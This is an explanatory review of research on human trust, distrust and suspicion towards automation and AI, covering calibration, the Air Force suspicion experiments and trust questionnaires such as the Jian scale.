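# Trust and distrust between people and automation, and their effect on control

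## What do trust, distrust and suspicion mean between people and machines?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together. Researchers try to explain when people leave a task to an automated system, when they check on it and when they take the task back. People make serious mistakes both by relying on automation too much and by relying on it too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

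Newer research applies the same terms to artificial intelligence, which *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes as a sophisticated form of automation. Some systems, in turn, assess the people who use them and then warn, restrict or override them.

A small example can separate trust, distrust and suspicion. An operator in a pasteurisation plant looks after a pump that feeds milk to a heater. She can set the pump's speed by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. If the flow is wrong, the batch spoils. Several of the field's best-known experiments simulate a plant like this.

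### Automation and supervisory control

Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". The pump controller controls a process. An alarm that monitors the flow sensor and a display that forecasts the tank's level are also automation, although neither controls the pump. An operator who ignores the forecast can still compare it with the tank's actual level. But if she gives up on the controller and runs the pump herself, she cannot watch the controller run it, so she gets no new evidence that it has improved. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust may not recover fully after a repair.

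When the controller runs the pump, the operator's job is supervisory control. She sets goals for the automation, watches it and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop on its own. It reads the flow, compares it with the value the operator entered, changes the pump's speed and reads the flow again. The broad sense also covers a computer that only condenses raw readings into a summary display, or that expands a short command into detailed actions without checking the result.

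Sheridan and Hennessy broke the supervisor's work into five steps. The operator plans the batch and chooses a flow. She instructs the controller by entering that value. She monitors the run, perhaps adjusting the value slightly, and intervenes by switching to manual if the flow drifts too far. Afterwards she learns from the run and changes her plan for the next batch. The small adjustments happen quickly, but the lessons reach the planning stage only after a long delay.

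A supervisor of a complex system cannot follow everything that happens inside it, so she must rely partly on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that an operator who does not trust the system's lower levels may spend much of her time checking them, and past some point will prefer to do the task herself. They added that her behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to her, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

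She can act on that preference only because she has control authority, meaning the right and the technical ability to determine what the system does at a given moment. In this plant she can take back control of the pump at any time, but some designs don't allow this.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions are necessary, because an operator would have no occasion to trust a controller if it could never fail or if a spoiled batch did no harm.

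Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of "trust in a machine". Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe their objection in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. On this view, real trust requires a partner who can act from good will or answer to a commitment, and a machine can do neither, so people merely rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat machines as things one can trust, whether or not the philosophers are right. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". That reply seems good enough for explaining what operators do, but it does not settle whether they ought to trust machines.

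Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into three:

- Performance is what the automation does. The operator has seen the controller hold the flow steady through hundreds of batches.
- Process is how it works. She knows that it corrects the speed in proportion to the error in the flow, and she thinks that a sensible method for this pump.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the plant now uses it for that. If they tuned it for milk and a manager starts sending cream down the line, she has a reason to doubt it before anything has gone wrong.

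These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. Purpose is harder to apply to a machine such as a pump controller, which has no good or ill will towards anyone. Lee and See argue that the machine embodies its designers' intentions. Everett and colleagues think such judgements matter more for newer AI systems, whose users also ask whether a system is ethical or sincere.

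Operators infer one ground for trust from another. A long run of good batches suggests that the method is sound, and a sound method suggests that the designers had this job in mind. Trust that rests on several grounds should therefore survive a period of poor performance better than trust that rests on the record alone, though Lee and See base this largely on studies of trust between people. Trust can also start from a ground other than the record. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and started out with high trust in its purpose.

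### Trust, intention and reliance

In everyday speech, "she trusts the controller" can mean that she thinks well of it, is willing to use it, or has switched it on. Lee and See separate these meanings using a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to automation or acting on its output.

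Others define trust as an intention rather than an attitude. In research on organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, showed that the two definitions fit together. A person compares how good the machine looks with how things look without its help, then decides whether to use it. Wisniewski and colleagues call that decision "trust" and the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". The substance is the same as in Lee and See, who use "trust" for the attitude.

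Trust in the pump's controller, the intention to use it and actual reliance on it can each occur without the others. The operator may think the controller is excellent but not want to use it because she thinks she is better at the task. (In this literature, self-confidence means the operator's belief in her own ability to do the task by hand.) She may intend to use the controller but have no time to enter the settings because the flow is already surging. Or she may pick the wrong mode and walk away believing the controller is running, so that she trusts it and intends to use it but is not actually using it. If two other machines need her at once, she may leave the pump to the controller even though she expects it to do badly. She may also rely on the controller without trusting it or meaning to rely on it, because the previous shift left the pump on automatic and she has not noticed.

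Everett and colleagues report that people often say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. They also describe the reverse, though the evidence for it is newer and thinner. In a cross-cultural study that is still a preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they shifted their own judgements about as much after advice from either. A log that shows the pump on automatic for six hours is therefore weak evidence about the operator's attitude. Finding out how strongly trust predicts reliance takes experiments.

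### Misuse, disuse and calibration

At any moment, the controller is about to handle the flow either correctly or incorrectly, and the operator either lets it run the pump or does not.

| | Operator leaves the pump to the controller | Operator runs the pump by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Controller would get the flow right | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
| Controller would get the flow wrong | Misuse | Appropriate refusal |

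The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They noted that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the operator's performance. Abuse is not in the table because the operator does not commit it, but it can lead her to misuse or disuse the automation.

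Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, not all or nothing as in the table, since real automation has many modes and an operator can hand over part of a task. A more serious problem is that one bad outcome does not prove misuse. Suppose the controller holds the flow in 95 batches out of 100 and the operator, working by hand, manages 90. If she always leaves the pump to the controller, five batches will land in the lower left cell. Unless she has some sign of which five, her best policy is still to rely on the controller every time. Misuse therefore has to mean relying when one should not, given what one could have known and what one could have done instead. Wisniewski and colleagues build this into their test of appropriate trust, which compares the likely gains and losses with and without the machine's help.

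Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, over the whole range of its behaviour. It does not belong to any of the four cells. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Trust above the line is too high and tends to lead to misuse, while trust below it is too low and tends to lead to disuse.

They add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the controller drops from 95 good batches in 100 to 70 and the operator's trust barely changes, her resolution is poor, even if her trust matched the controller's capability before. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or time. With high specificity, she can doubt the pump controller this morning, while the feed is running thick, without doubting the heater's controller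 or the pump controller tomorrow.

A person whose trust in a machine is perfectly calibrated can still make the wrong choice about whether to rely on it. Suppose a new operator judges correctly that an older controller holds the flow 80 times in 100. She would manage 95 by hand but believes she would manage only 60, so she leaves the pump to the controller. Her choice is wrong because she underestimates her own ability, even though her trust in the controller is accurate. Wisniewski and colleagues use cases like this to object to definitions of appropriateness based only on trust and capability.

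For alarms, Lee and See take from Meyer a distinction between reliance and compliance. An operator relies on a plant's flow alarm when she stays passive while it is silent, and complies with it when she responds to its sounding. She can comply without relying, for example by rushing to every alarm but still glancing at the flow meter every few minutes in case the alarm has missed something. Checking the meter less often than the alarm's error rate and the stakes warrant is called complacency.

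### Distrust and suspicion

Distrust is the expectation that an agent will fail or harm one's goals, and researchers disagree about whether it is more than low trust. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, for trust that falls short of what the system can do. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield developed the concept of state suspicion in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (2014). It is a temporary state that combines uncertainty, perceived malicious intent and an active search for explanations. For example, an operator who distrusts a tank's controller expects it to overfill the tank, while a suspicious operator wonders whether somebody has tampered with it and starts reading the logs.

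### When the machine judges the person

The controller might also log every manual run. If the operator let the flow leave the safe range in six of the last twenty runs, the controller blocks her next attempt to switch to manual mode. People might say that the machine suspects her. The word is a convenient label for a machine scoring a person as unreliable, impaired or hostile, and changing its behaviour when the score crosses a threshold that somebody chose. It doesn't imply that the machine feels anything.

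Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, sketched how such a system might work. The computer builds a model of one user over many interactions. The model could consist of conditional probabilities, such as the probability that this operator will cut the pump in time when the tank is nearly full and the flow is high. The computer might then offer her an easier display, or disable some of her options to simplify her task or prevent damage. Either her long record or a short-term prediction of trouble could trigger the change. Sheridan presented this as a concept, without data. The computed estimate of how far a machine can rely on a person for a task is often called artificial trust.

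Judging an operator unreliable is different from judging them impaired or hostile, but one action can be consistent with all three judgments. An order to run the pump at a dangerous speed might come from an operator who never learned the limits, one who is half asleep or a saboteur. A warning may help the first two but won't stop the saboteur. Locking the controls stops all three, but it also takes control authority away from a person who may be right about the pump when the controller is wrong. The two-by-two table also applies when the machine decides whether to leave the task to the person.

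A machine's score for a person is separate from the person's belief that the machine suspects her. A controller may rate an operator as unreliable and narrow the range of speeds it accepts from her, and she may never find out. Or it may block manual mode because a valve is under maintenance, and she may conclude that somebody has marked her down and resent the machine, although no score exists.

Whether people delegate a task can depend on how trustworthy they think they appear to their partner, at least when they believe the partner is human. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could delegate control of the pump. Some delegated to an automatic controller. Others thought they were delegating to another operator, but the same automatic controller did the work. Participants who thought they had a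 human partner handed over the pump more readily if they believed they appeared untrustworthy to that partner. This belief made no such difference for those who knew they were using the automatic controller.

Lee and See attribute the contrast to a lack of symmetry, because people know that other people form opinions of them but do not expect a pump controller to do so. A controller that scores its operator and acts on the score would restore part of the symmetry, so the finding may not hold for such machines. The effect would depend greatly on what the machine tells its user. Sheridan left open whether the computer should give its reasons for restricting someone, though he noted research on computer etiquette suggesting that users prefer to know them. If the computer gives no reasons, the operator has to guess whether the fault lies with her, the milk or the pump.

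## How does suspicion differ from distrust, and what triggers it?

An operator who cannot tell why a machine is misbehaving may begin to wonder whether somebody is causing the problem on purpose. Much of the research on this suspicion comes from a programme that the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded between 2014 and 2017. Suspicion matters to an air force because people who supervise military systems may have to notice when those systems are under attack.

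### A verdict or an open question

Suppose a driver leads a convoy of supply trucks through a city and follows a computerised route planner. Her commander has warned her that an enemy may have hacked it. This morning the planner picks a road where a bomb went off last week.

If the driver distrusts the route planner, she expects more bad routes from it. She may blame an enemy or a bug, but she has made up her mind, so she puts the planner away and works from a paper map. If she is only suspicious, she is still undecided, because an enemy might have altered the planner, its records might be out of date, or engineers might have cleared the road since. She compares the next suggestion with her own map and radios another driver to ask what his planner recommends.

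Bobko and colleagues define suspicion as the simultaneous occurrence of uncertainty, perceived malicious intent and cognitive activity (the search for explanations). Once the driver is sure that an enemy controls the planner, she is no longer uncertain, and she distrusts it rather than suspects it. If she is unsure but thinks only of bugs, she is troubleshooting. If she vaguely senses that somebody is tampering but gives it no further thought, she isn't suspicious by this definition either, although many people would call her suspicious in everyday speech.

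The malicious intent may lie with people rather than the machine. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) lists the technology's developer, the organisation using it and a hacker as possible suspects. In this account, a suspicious user repeatedly gathers information, weighs it and considers whether somebody is using the technology against her, putting off the decision to trust or distrust until she knows enough. Keeping this up takes effort, so suspicion should not last. In preliminary findings from one of the programme's studies, with 370 participants, suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined, as expected.

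Bobko and colleagues argue that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. Distrust can be a settled verdict and still lead to suspicion if the two concern different things. The driver may be certain that the planner gives bad routes and still wonder whether sabotage is the reason. Suspicion may also lead to distrust. In *Explaining the Engenderment and Role of Consumer Ambivalence in E-Commerce*, Moody, Lowry and Galletta treat suspicion as one of the causes of distrust in online shopping.

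The model's possible triggers for suspicion include technology that performs differently from what the user expected or gives her incomplete information. Some people may also be more prone to suspicion, such as those with high mental ability or little faith in humanity. When Calhoun and colleagues wrote, researchers had yet to test most of the situational triggers.

### Measuring the state and the tendency

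To test any of this, researchers need to measure suspicion. Bobko and his colleague Odle-Dusseau collected questionnaire items from earlier studies and interviewed five undergraduates about times when they had become suspicious while using a computer. They tried out a first version on 52 bank employees and revised it. Bobko and three co-authors published the result, the State Suspicion Index, in *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models* (2014). Respondents say how far they agree with 20 statements about something that has just happened to them. The statements fall into four groups:

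- Perceived malicious intent, with six items such as "I felt like I was being taken advantage of."
- Uncertainty, with five items such as "During the event, I was uncertain as to what would eventually happen."
- Cognitive activity, with four items such as "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual."
- Overall suspicion, with five items such as "I was on my guard when interacting with this entity."

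The groups of items overlap somewhat. One uncertainty item concerns whether the people involved were truthful, which also relates to their intentions. Four of the six items on malicious intent are reverse-scored statements of trust, such as having confidence in the integrity of the process. A respondent who merely has low trust will therefore score like one who perceives malice.

The Suspicion Propensity Index measures a lasting tendency to become suspicious. Respondents read 11 everyday scenarios, each with four possible reactions, and rate how accurately each reaction describes them. In one scenario, their computer slows down during a search. Carrying on with the search indicates trust. Worrying that somebody is hacking in indicates uncertainty and perceived malice, while trying to explain the slowness indicates uncertainty and cognitive activity. Feeling certain that something is very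 wrong and shutting the computer down at once indicates paranoia, which the designers understood as irrational distrust held without any doubt.

That scoring correctly separates suspicion from a verdict, but it counts some sensible verdicts as paranoid. In another scenario, a stranger with pamphlets and a clipboard rings the doorbell. Respondents who would be certain that this was an unwanted solicitation and would keep quiet score towards paranoia, and only those who would invite the stranger in score towards trust.

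More than 500 students at Wright State University in Ohio completed an early version of the Suspicion Propensity Index. Students with higher scores tended to be higher in paranoia, neuroticism and negative mood. Scores showed no relation to general willingness to trust, but the measure of that willingness was unreliable in this sample, and a later study found the expected negative relation. In *Recognizing Potential Cyberspace Warriors Through the Use of Suspicion Propensity Index*, Strang explored using the index to select Air Force personnel for cyber operations, on the theory that competent cyber operators tend to be suspicious.

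### The convoy experiment

The programme's most fully reported experiment put students in roughly the position of the convoy driver. Calhoun and colleagues report that 261 undergraduates, with an average age of 20, chose routes for a simulated military convoy. On each trial they saw a map with three possible routes, the sites of earlier bombs and areas of recent hostile activity, along with details such as each route's length, traffic and fuel requirement. An automated adviser then recommended a route by voice and text. After choosing, the students learned whether their route was the best of the three, a pass or a fail. Those who performed above average entered a draw for gift cards.

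During training, the researchers told every participant that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser. The experiment had two practice trials and six test trials, and the researchers varied two things between participants.

One factor was the quality of the advice. The adviser always recommended the best route to some students and the worst route to others. In the mixed condition, it recommended the best, middling and worst routes twice each.

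The other was cognitive load, meaning how much attention the task demanded. Some students worked without time pressure, some had to calculate the fuel requirement by hand, some had 15 seconds per trial, and some had both burdens. The researchers later merged the two groups with a single burden into one "moderate" group because the two had not differed in early analyses.

Each student filled in the State Suspicion Index only once, after the first, third or last test trial, because the researchers worried that asking repeatedly would itself make people suspicious.

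They expected the mixed adviser to arouse the most suspicion, because an adviser that is always right or always wrong is predictable and so should leave less uncertainty. Instead, the always-wrong adviser aroused the most suspicion and the always-right adviser the least, with the mixed adviser in between. They also predicted that suspicion would fall as load rose, because suspicion takes mental effort and a busy person has less to spare, and it generally did.

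The table gives the effect sizes as eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for.

| Measure | Quality of advice | Cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion, all 20 items | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Perceived malicious intent | 0.11 | Not significant |
| Uncertainty | 0.04 | Not significant |
| Cognitive activity | Not significant | 0.03 |
| Overall-suspicion items | Not significant | 0.02 |

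Most of these effects are small. The quality of the advice accounted for 5% of the variation in total suspicion, and load accounted for 3%. Calhoun and colleagues report in their results section that load had no significant effect on perceived malicious intent, but in their discussion they list malicious intent among the things that fell.

The results in the table are a problem for the idea that suspicion is a single state whose components occur together. Bad advice made students perceive more malice but didn't detectably make them think harder about explanations. Load reduced this thinking but left perceived malice roughly unchanged. The pattern may partly reflect poor measurement, since the cognitive activity items had the lowest internal consistency (an alpha of 0.65, against 0.92 for the full questionnaire).

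A factor analysis, which tests whether answers cluster as the theory predicts, gave only limited support to the four groups of items. A model with four related factors fitted better than two single-factor models, but its comparative fit index was 0.85, below the usual minimum of 0.90, and its error of approximation was 0.09, above the usual maximum of 0.08. Calhoun and colleagues call the fit marginal.

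Three further predictions about load failed. Calhoun and colleagues expected high load to leave everyone similarly unsuspicious, but it did not reduce the spread of scores. They also expected load to weaken the effects of the adviser's performance and of the student's general willingness to trust, because a student with no attention to spare could not become suspicious for any reason. Neither interaction was significant on any of the five measures. The researchers suggest that either suspicion takes less effort than theorized or the load was too light, because students could have skipped the fuel calculation and concentrated on the routes.

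If the effect of load is real, an attacker would benefit from striking when operators are busy. But the effect is too small to reliably predict from an operator's workload whether they will detect an attack.

### Does suspicion need uncertainty?

The convoy result contradicts the prediction that erratic performance arouses the most suspicion. Calhoun and colleagues conclude that how well a technology performs matters more than how consistently. It is harder to tell whether the result also undermines the claim that suspicion requires uncertainty, because a student could be uncertain about two different things.

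A student can be uncertain about what the adviser will do next and about why it does so. Once the student notices that an adviser always picks the worst route, little doubt remains about what it will do next. A broken adviser that chose at random among three routes would pick the worst one six times in a row only once in 729 attempts. A student who has heard that enemies may have hacked the system therefore has good reason to think sabotage more likely than random error, but may still not be sure. On this reading, the always-wrong adviser aroused the most suspicion because its errors looked deliberate, which fits the finding that perceived malicious intent had the largest effect in the experiment. Uncertainty about motive could then still be essential to suspicion.

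The uncertainty scores give this reading some support. If consistently bad advice had removed the students' uncertainty, the scores should have been highest with the mixed adviser, but Calhoun and colleagues report no such peak.

About a third of the students rated their suspicion after a single test trial, before they could have known whether the adviser would be consistent. The researchers combined these early ratings with the later ones, so the experiment was a weaker test of consistency than its design suggests.

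A less favourable reading is that many students had concluded that the adviser was hostile, and the questionnaire recorded their distrust as suspicion. This could easily happen, because the convoy experiment used a seven-point version and averaged all 20 items, so a high score did not require all the components of suspicion to occur together, as the definition does. A student who was certain that the enemy controlled the adviser, and had stopped thinking about it, would give the highest rating to every item on malicious intent and overall suspicion and the lowest to every item on uncertainty and cognitive activity. Her average would be 4.3, above the midpoint of 4, although by the definition she would not be suspicious.

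A better test would be to count how many students scored high on every component at once, or to ask them directly whether they had reached a conclusion about the adviser. The experiment shows that bad advice increases scores on a suspicion questionnaire among people who already know that an attack is possible. Because everyone received the hacking warning, the experiment cannot show how much the warning contributed to those scores.

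### Suspicion in groups and in the brain

Operators often work in crews, and a colleague's remark may also trigger suspicion. Bobko and three co-workers tested this with 31 participants, who watched videos of students explaining their test scores without knowing which students had cheated. Participants were more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group. The increase was larger when a group member secretly working for the researchers voiced suspicion.

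Psychologists have found that discussion tends to strengthen a leaning that members of a group already share. The researchers suspected that one suspicious person would be enough to start this effect. If so, it would matter in a control room, where a single doubter might prompt a useful check or turn the whole crew against a reliable system. But the sample was tiny, and Calhoun and colleagues call the effects large without giving figures. The participants were also judging people who might have lied about cheating, and no one has tested whether suspicion of a machine spreads in the same way.

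Another group in the programme looked for signs of suspicion in brain activity. Ten people watched video messages from a partner while on-screen text told them to be suspicious or trusting. The researchers measured brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the skull, and expected to see activity in regions that people use to work out what others are thinking. Calhoun and colleagues report the design but no findings. *Human-Machine Trust Research* (Lyons, 2015), a set of slides from the Air Force laboratory, lists a different region, the anterior cingulate cortex, as a possible marker of suspicion, and cites related work by the same group.

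Ten people are too few to establish a marker of suspicion, but the instruction to be suspicious is a more serious problem. Elsewhere in their report, Calhoun and colleagues suggest that such an explicit instruction may leave people with no uncertainty, and so with little suspicion in the model's sense. A brain signal that follows the instruction could come from the effort of obeying it.

### Suspected attacks on an unmanned vehicle

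Later experiments used military personnel and simulated cyberattacks. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 32 Air Force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle through eight scenarios. An automated aid called Sentinel monitored the vehicle for attacks and alerted the officer when it detected one. The researchers staged an attack without an alert in some scenarios and an alert without an attack in others.

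The officers became more suspicious when an attack and an alert occurred together, but not when an alert occurred alone. Gay's dissertation from the same line of research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that an alert prompts operators to search more widely for information, and that they become suspicious if they find something wrong. An officer who received a false alarm would check the vehicle, find it behaving normally and move on, which would explain why 95.3% of responses to false alarms were highly desirable.

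Officers did worse when an attack took place and Sentinel stayed silent. They grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely. Gay and colleagues classed 17.2% of them as less desirable and a further 21.9% as over-reliance. (These percentages fit 64 responses, or two per officer, so 21.9% would be 14 decisions.) The officers could tell that something was wrong without the alarm, but its silence may have made it harder to decide what to do.

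Across the experiment, officers who were more suspicious made worse and slower decisions. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion impairs operators, because the staged attacks probably made the task harder and the officers more suspicious at the same time. To test whether suspicion itself harms performance, researchers would have to raise suspicion in some officers while keeping the attack the same.

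The two accounts also disagree on speed. Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that more suspicious officers responded faster. But Gay may have scored response time so that higher numbers meant faster responses, in which case the two accounts agree.

Drawing on interviews and an experiment, Alshammari (2019), in *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, recommended training operators of unmanned systems to detect and respond to cyberattacks. The officers' difficulty with the silent alarm suggests that such training should cover what to do after noticing a problem, since noticing it was not their main difficulty.

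### Are trust, distrust and suspicion independent?

Researchers have disagreed about how closely suspicion is tied to trust and distrust. In *Trustworthiness and IT Suspicion*, Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2011) studied suspicion of information technology and how it relates to similar concepts. Lyons summarised the finding in slides, describing trust, distrust and suspicion as "orthogonal". If so, knowing how much a person trusts a system does not help predict how suspicious they are of it.

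Calhoun and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call trust and suspicion incompatible because suspicion requires uncertainty, which is absent in trust. This can be reconciled with Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires an uncertain outcome, because an outcome can be uncertain without the person feeling any doubt. The convoy driver cannot know that the road ahead is safe, but if she trusts the planner, she isn't wondering about its motives.

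If the two states exclude each other, trusting people should be less suspicious. In the convoy experiment they were, but only slightly. Correlations between general willingness to trust and most of the suspicion scores ran from −0.15 to −0.21, so willingness to trust accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in those scores. This is weak evidence for either side, because a person's general willingness to trust may only weakly predict her reaction to one particular adviser, and the experiment did not measure how much the students trusted or distrusted that adviser.

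Newer research suggests that trust, distrust and suspicion are closely related as general tendencies. In *A Bifactor Model of Trait Trust, Distrust, and Suspicion*, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2022) analysed questionnaires on all three and found that a model with one common factor fitted best. That factor was practically identical to an established personality measure of trust, and they concluded that the three tendencies lie on a single continuum. Alarcon also co-authored the 2011 paper.

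Capiola, Alarcon and colleagues (2022), in *The Same or Different*, reached a similar conclusion about trust and distrust of a partner. Participants played a game in which the partner's behaviour was either trusting or distrusting. Ratings of trust and distrust were highly correlated, and the partner's behaviour affected both to a similar degree. The study did not test suspicion.

The claim that suspicion is independent of trust therefore looks weak for lasting tendencies, but it remains open for a passing state of suspicion towards one machine. Correlations may be misleading in the second case. If suspicion were low both in people who fully trust a system and in people who have firmly concluded that it is hostile, but high in people who are undecided, it would depend heavily on trust. The correlation between the two could still be close to zero, because a correlation coefficient only detects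 relationships that are roughly linear.

Bobko and colleagues' model implies a hump of this kind. The convoy researchers similarly predicted that the mixed adviser would arouse the most suspicion, but they did not find this. Either the hump does not exist, or it cannot be detected with a questionnaire that gives high scores to people who have already made up their minds.

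## How are trust and distrust measured?

In the convoy experiment, the same average score on the suspicion questionnaire could reflect several states of mind. The most popular trust questionnaire has the same weakness. Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly, but they can ask people about it, infer it from what people do, or look for signs of it in the eyes, skin and brain. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 such measures. The most common was a set of questions that researchers had written for their own study, often just one question about how much the participant trusted the system. Because these questions vary, results are hard to compare between studies.

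| Kind of measure | What it captures | What else affects it | Use during operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The attitude, as the person reports it | Wording, memory, pressure to give the expected answer | At pauses or after a shift |
| Behaviour | Reliance, compliance, checking, takeover | Workload, risk, self-confidence, the cost of checking | Continuously, from system logs |
| Physiological signal | Attention, arousal or brain activity that may accompany trust | Workload, anxiety, noticing an error | Continuously for eyes, skin and some brain sensors |

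### The Jian scale

Among questionnaires with a published source, researchers most often use the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team built it. Earlier questionnaires started from a theory of trust, but the team wanted to start from how people use the words "trust" and "distrust".

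Seven graduate students in linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust, and classified 138 words as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The researchers dropped most of the unrelated or ambiguous words and added others from the students' descriptions, which left 96. Another 120 students then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. In the last study, participants judged the similarity of pairs of words from a shorter list. The researchers grouped the words into clusters and wrote one statement for each of 12 clusters.

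The first five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it is underhanded, the respondent is suspicious of it, the respondent is wary of it, and its actions will do harm. The other seven express trust and cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust itself and familiarity. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

Researchers score the answers in two ways, as Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) note in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Some reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all 12 answers. Others leave the distrust answers unreversed and average the trust and distrust answers separately.

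Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales (2025) point out that the researchers who developed the scale tested words but published statements. The researchers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The reviewers also call the factor analysis non-standard.

The item on familiarity shows what can go wrong. The students had judged familiarity unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept the item because older questionnaires had included it. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* and found that this item's correlation with the total score was only 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for the item on confidence. This is unsurprising, since an operator can be familiar with a controller that she knows is useless.

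Critics also charge that the scale itself biases the answers. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested this and found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. The wording and the order of the items could both contribute. Few people would call a pump controller underhanded, even if it performed badly, and after reverse scoring each denial counts as high trust. The items about deception and injury also come before the milder ones about reliability, so an ordinary machine may look good by comparison. Shuffling the items would address only the order. A constant skew does little harm when researchers compare two designs, but it is a serious problem if they read a score as an absolute level of trust.

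### Validation for AI and a three-item version

McGrath and colleagues ran four studies to test whether the scale works for AI. The first two had 270 American participants each, and each participant read a short story about one AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The researchers varied the system's performance in one study and its integrity in the other. In the poor-performance version of the phone story, the assistant's top choice had bad reception and too little data. In the low-integrity version, phone companies had paid for the top places on its list.

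Participants gave higher trust scores to the better system in all six comparisons, by about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to different items rise and fall together, was 0.94 in both studies.

Twelve items are too many to answer every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues picked three that performed well: being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. They tested this short form with two new groups of 182 and 180 participants. About half of the participants answered the short form, and the rest answered the full scale.

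| | Full scale (12 items) | Short form (3 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, both studies | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Difference between good and poor performance, in standard deviations | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Difference between high and low integrity, in standard deviations | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Variation in intention to use the system that the full model explained | 80% and 76% | 85% and 88% |

The short form did at least as well as the full scale on these tests, even on integrity, which none of its three items mentions. But the tests were fairly easy. Participants read about the systems and never used them, and the stories described obvious successes and failures. Participants also rated whether they would follow the system's recommendation, and these ratings served as the outcome. Someone who has just rated a system as reliable will probably say they would follow it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions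 are a limited substitute for behaviour.

### One dimension or two?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Their main evidence was that words with high average ratings for trust had low average ratings for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. This shows that the words have opposite meanings, but not that an operator who has much of one attitude must have little of the other. A driver could trust her car to stay in its lane and distrust its braking, even if everyone agrees that "betray" is close in meaning to distrust and far from trust.

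Later analyses of people's answers to the scale mostly found two dimensions. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a 2008 analysis by Spain and colleagues found that trust and distrust were separate but related factors. Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger, preregistered test in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly, and only a model with separate trust and distrust factors reached acceptable quality.

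McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, although the item on being wary belonged partly to both. In their second sample, the better of two models had a comparative fit index of 0.96, which is good, and an error of approximation of 0.09, above the 0.06 they cite as the limit for a good fit. Both models had two factors, so this comparison did not test whether two factors fit better than one.

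Despite this result, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the scale is fit to measure a single concept, because its alpha is so high. That inference is weak, because a scale can have an alpha about as high as the observed one and still contain two distinct groups of items. For 12 items with an average correlation of *r*, the standardised alpha is 12*r* / (1 + 11*r*). Suppose that, after reverse scoring, items correlate at 0.7 within their own group and at 0.4 with items in the other group. The average over all 66 pairs is then 0.54, and alpha is 0.93.

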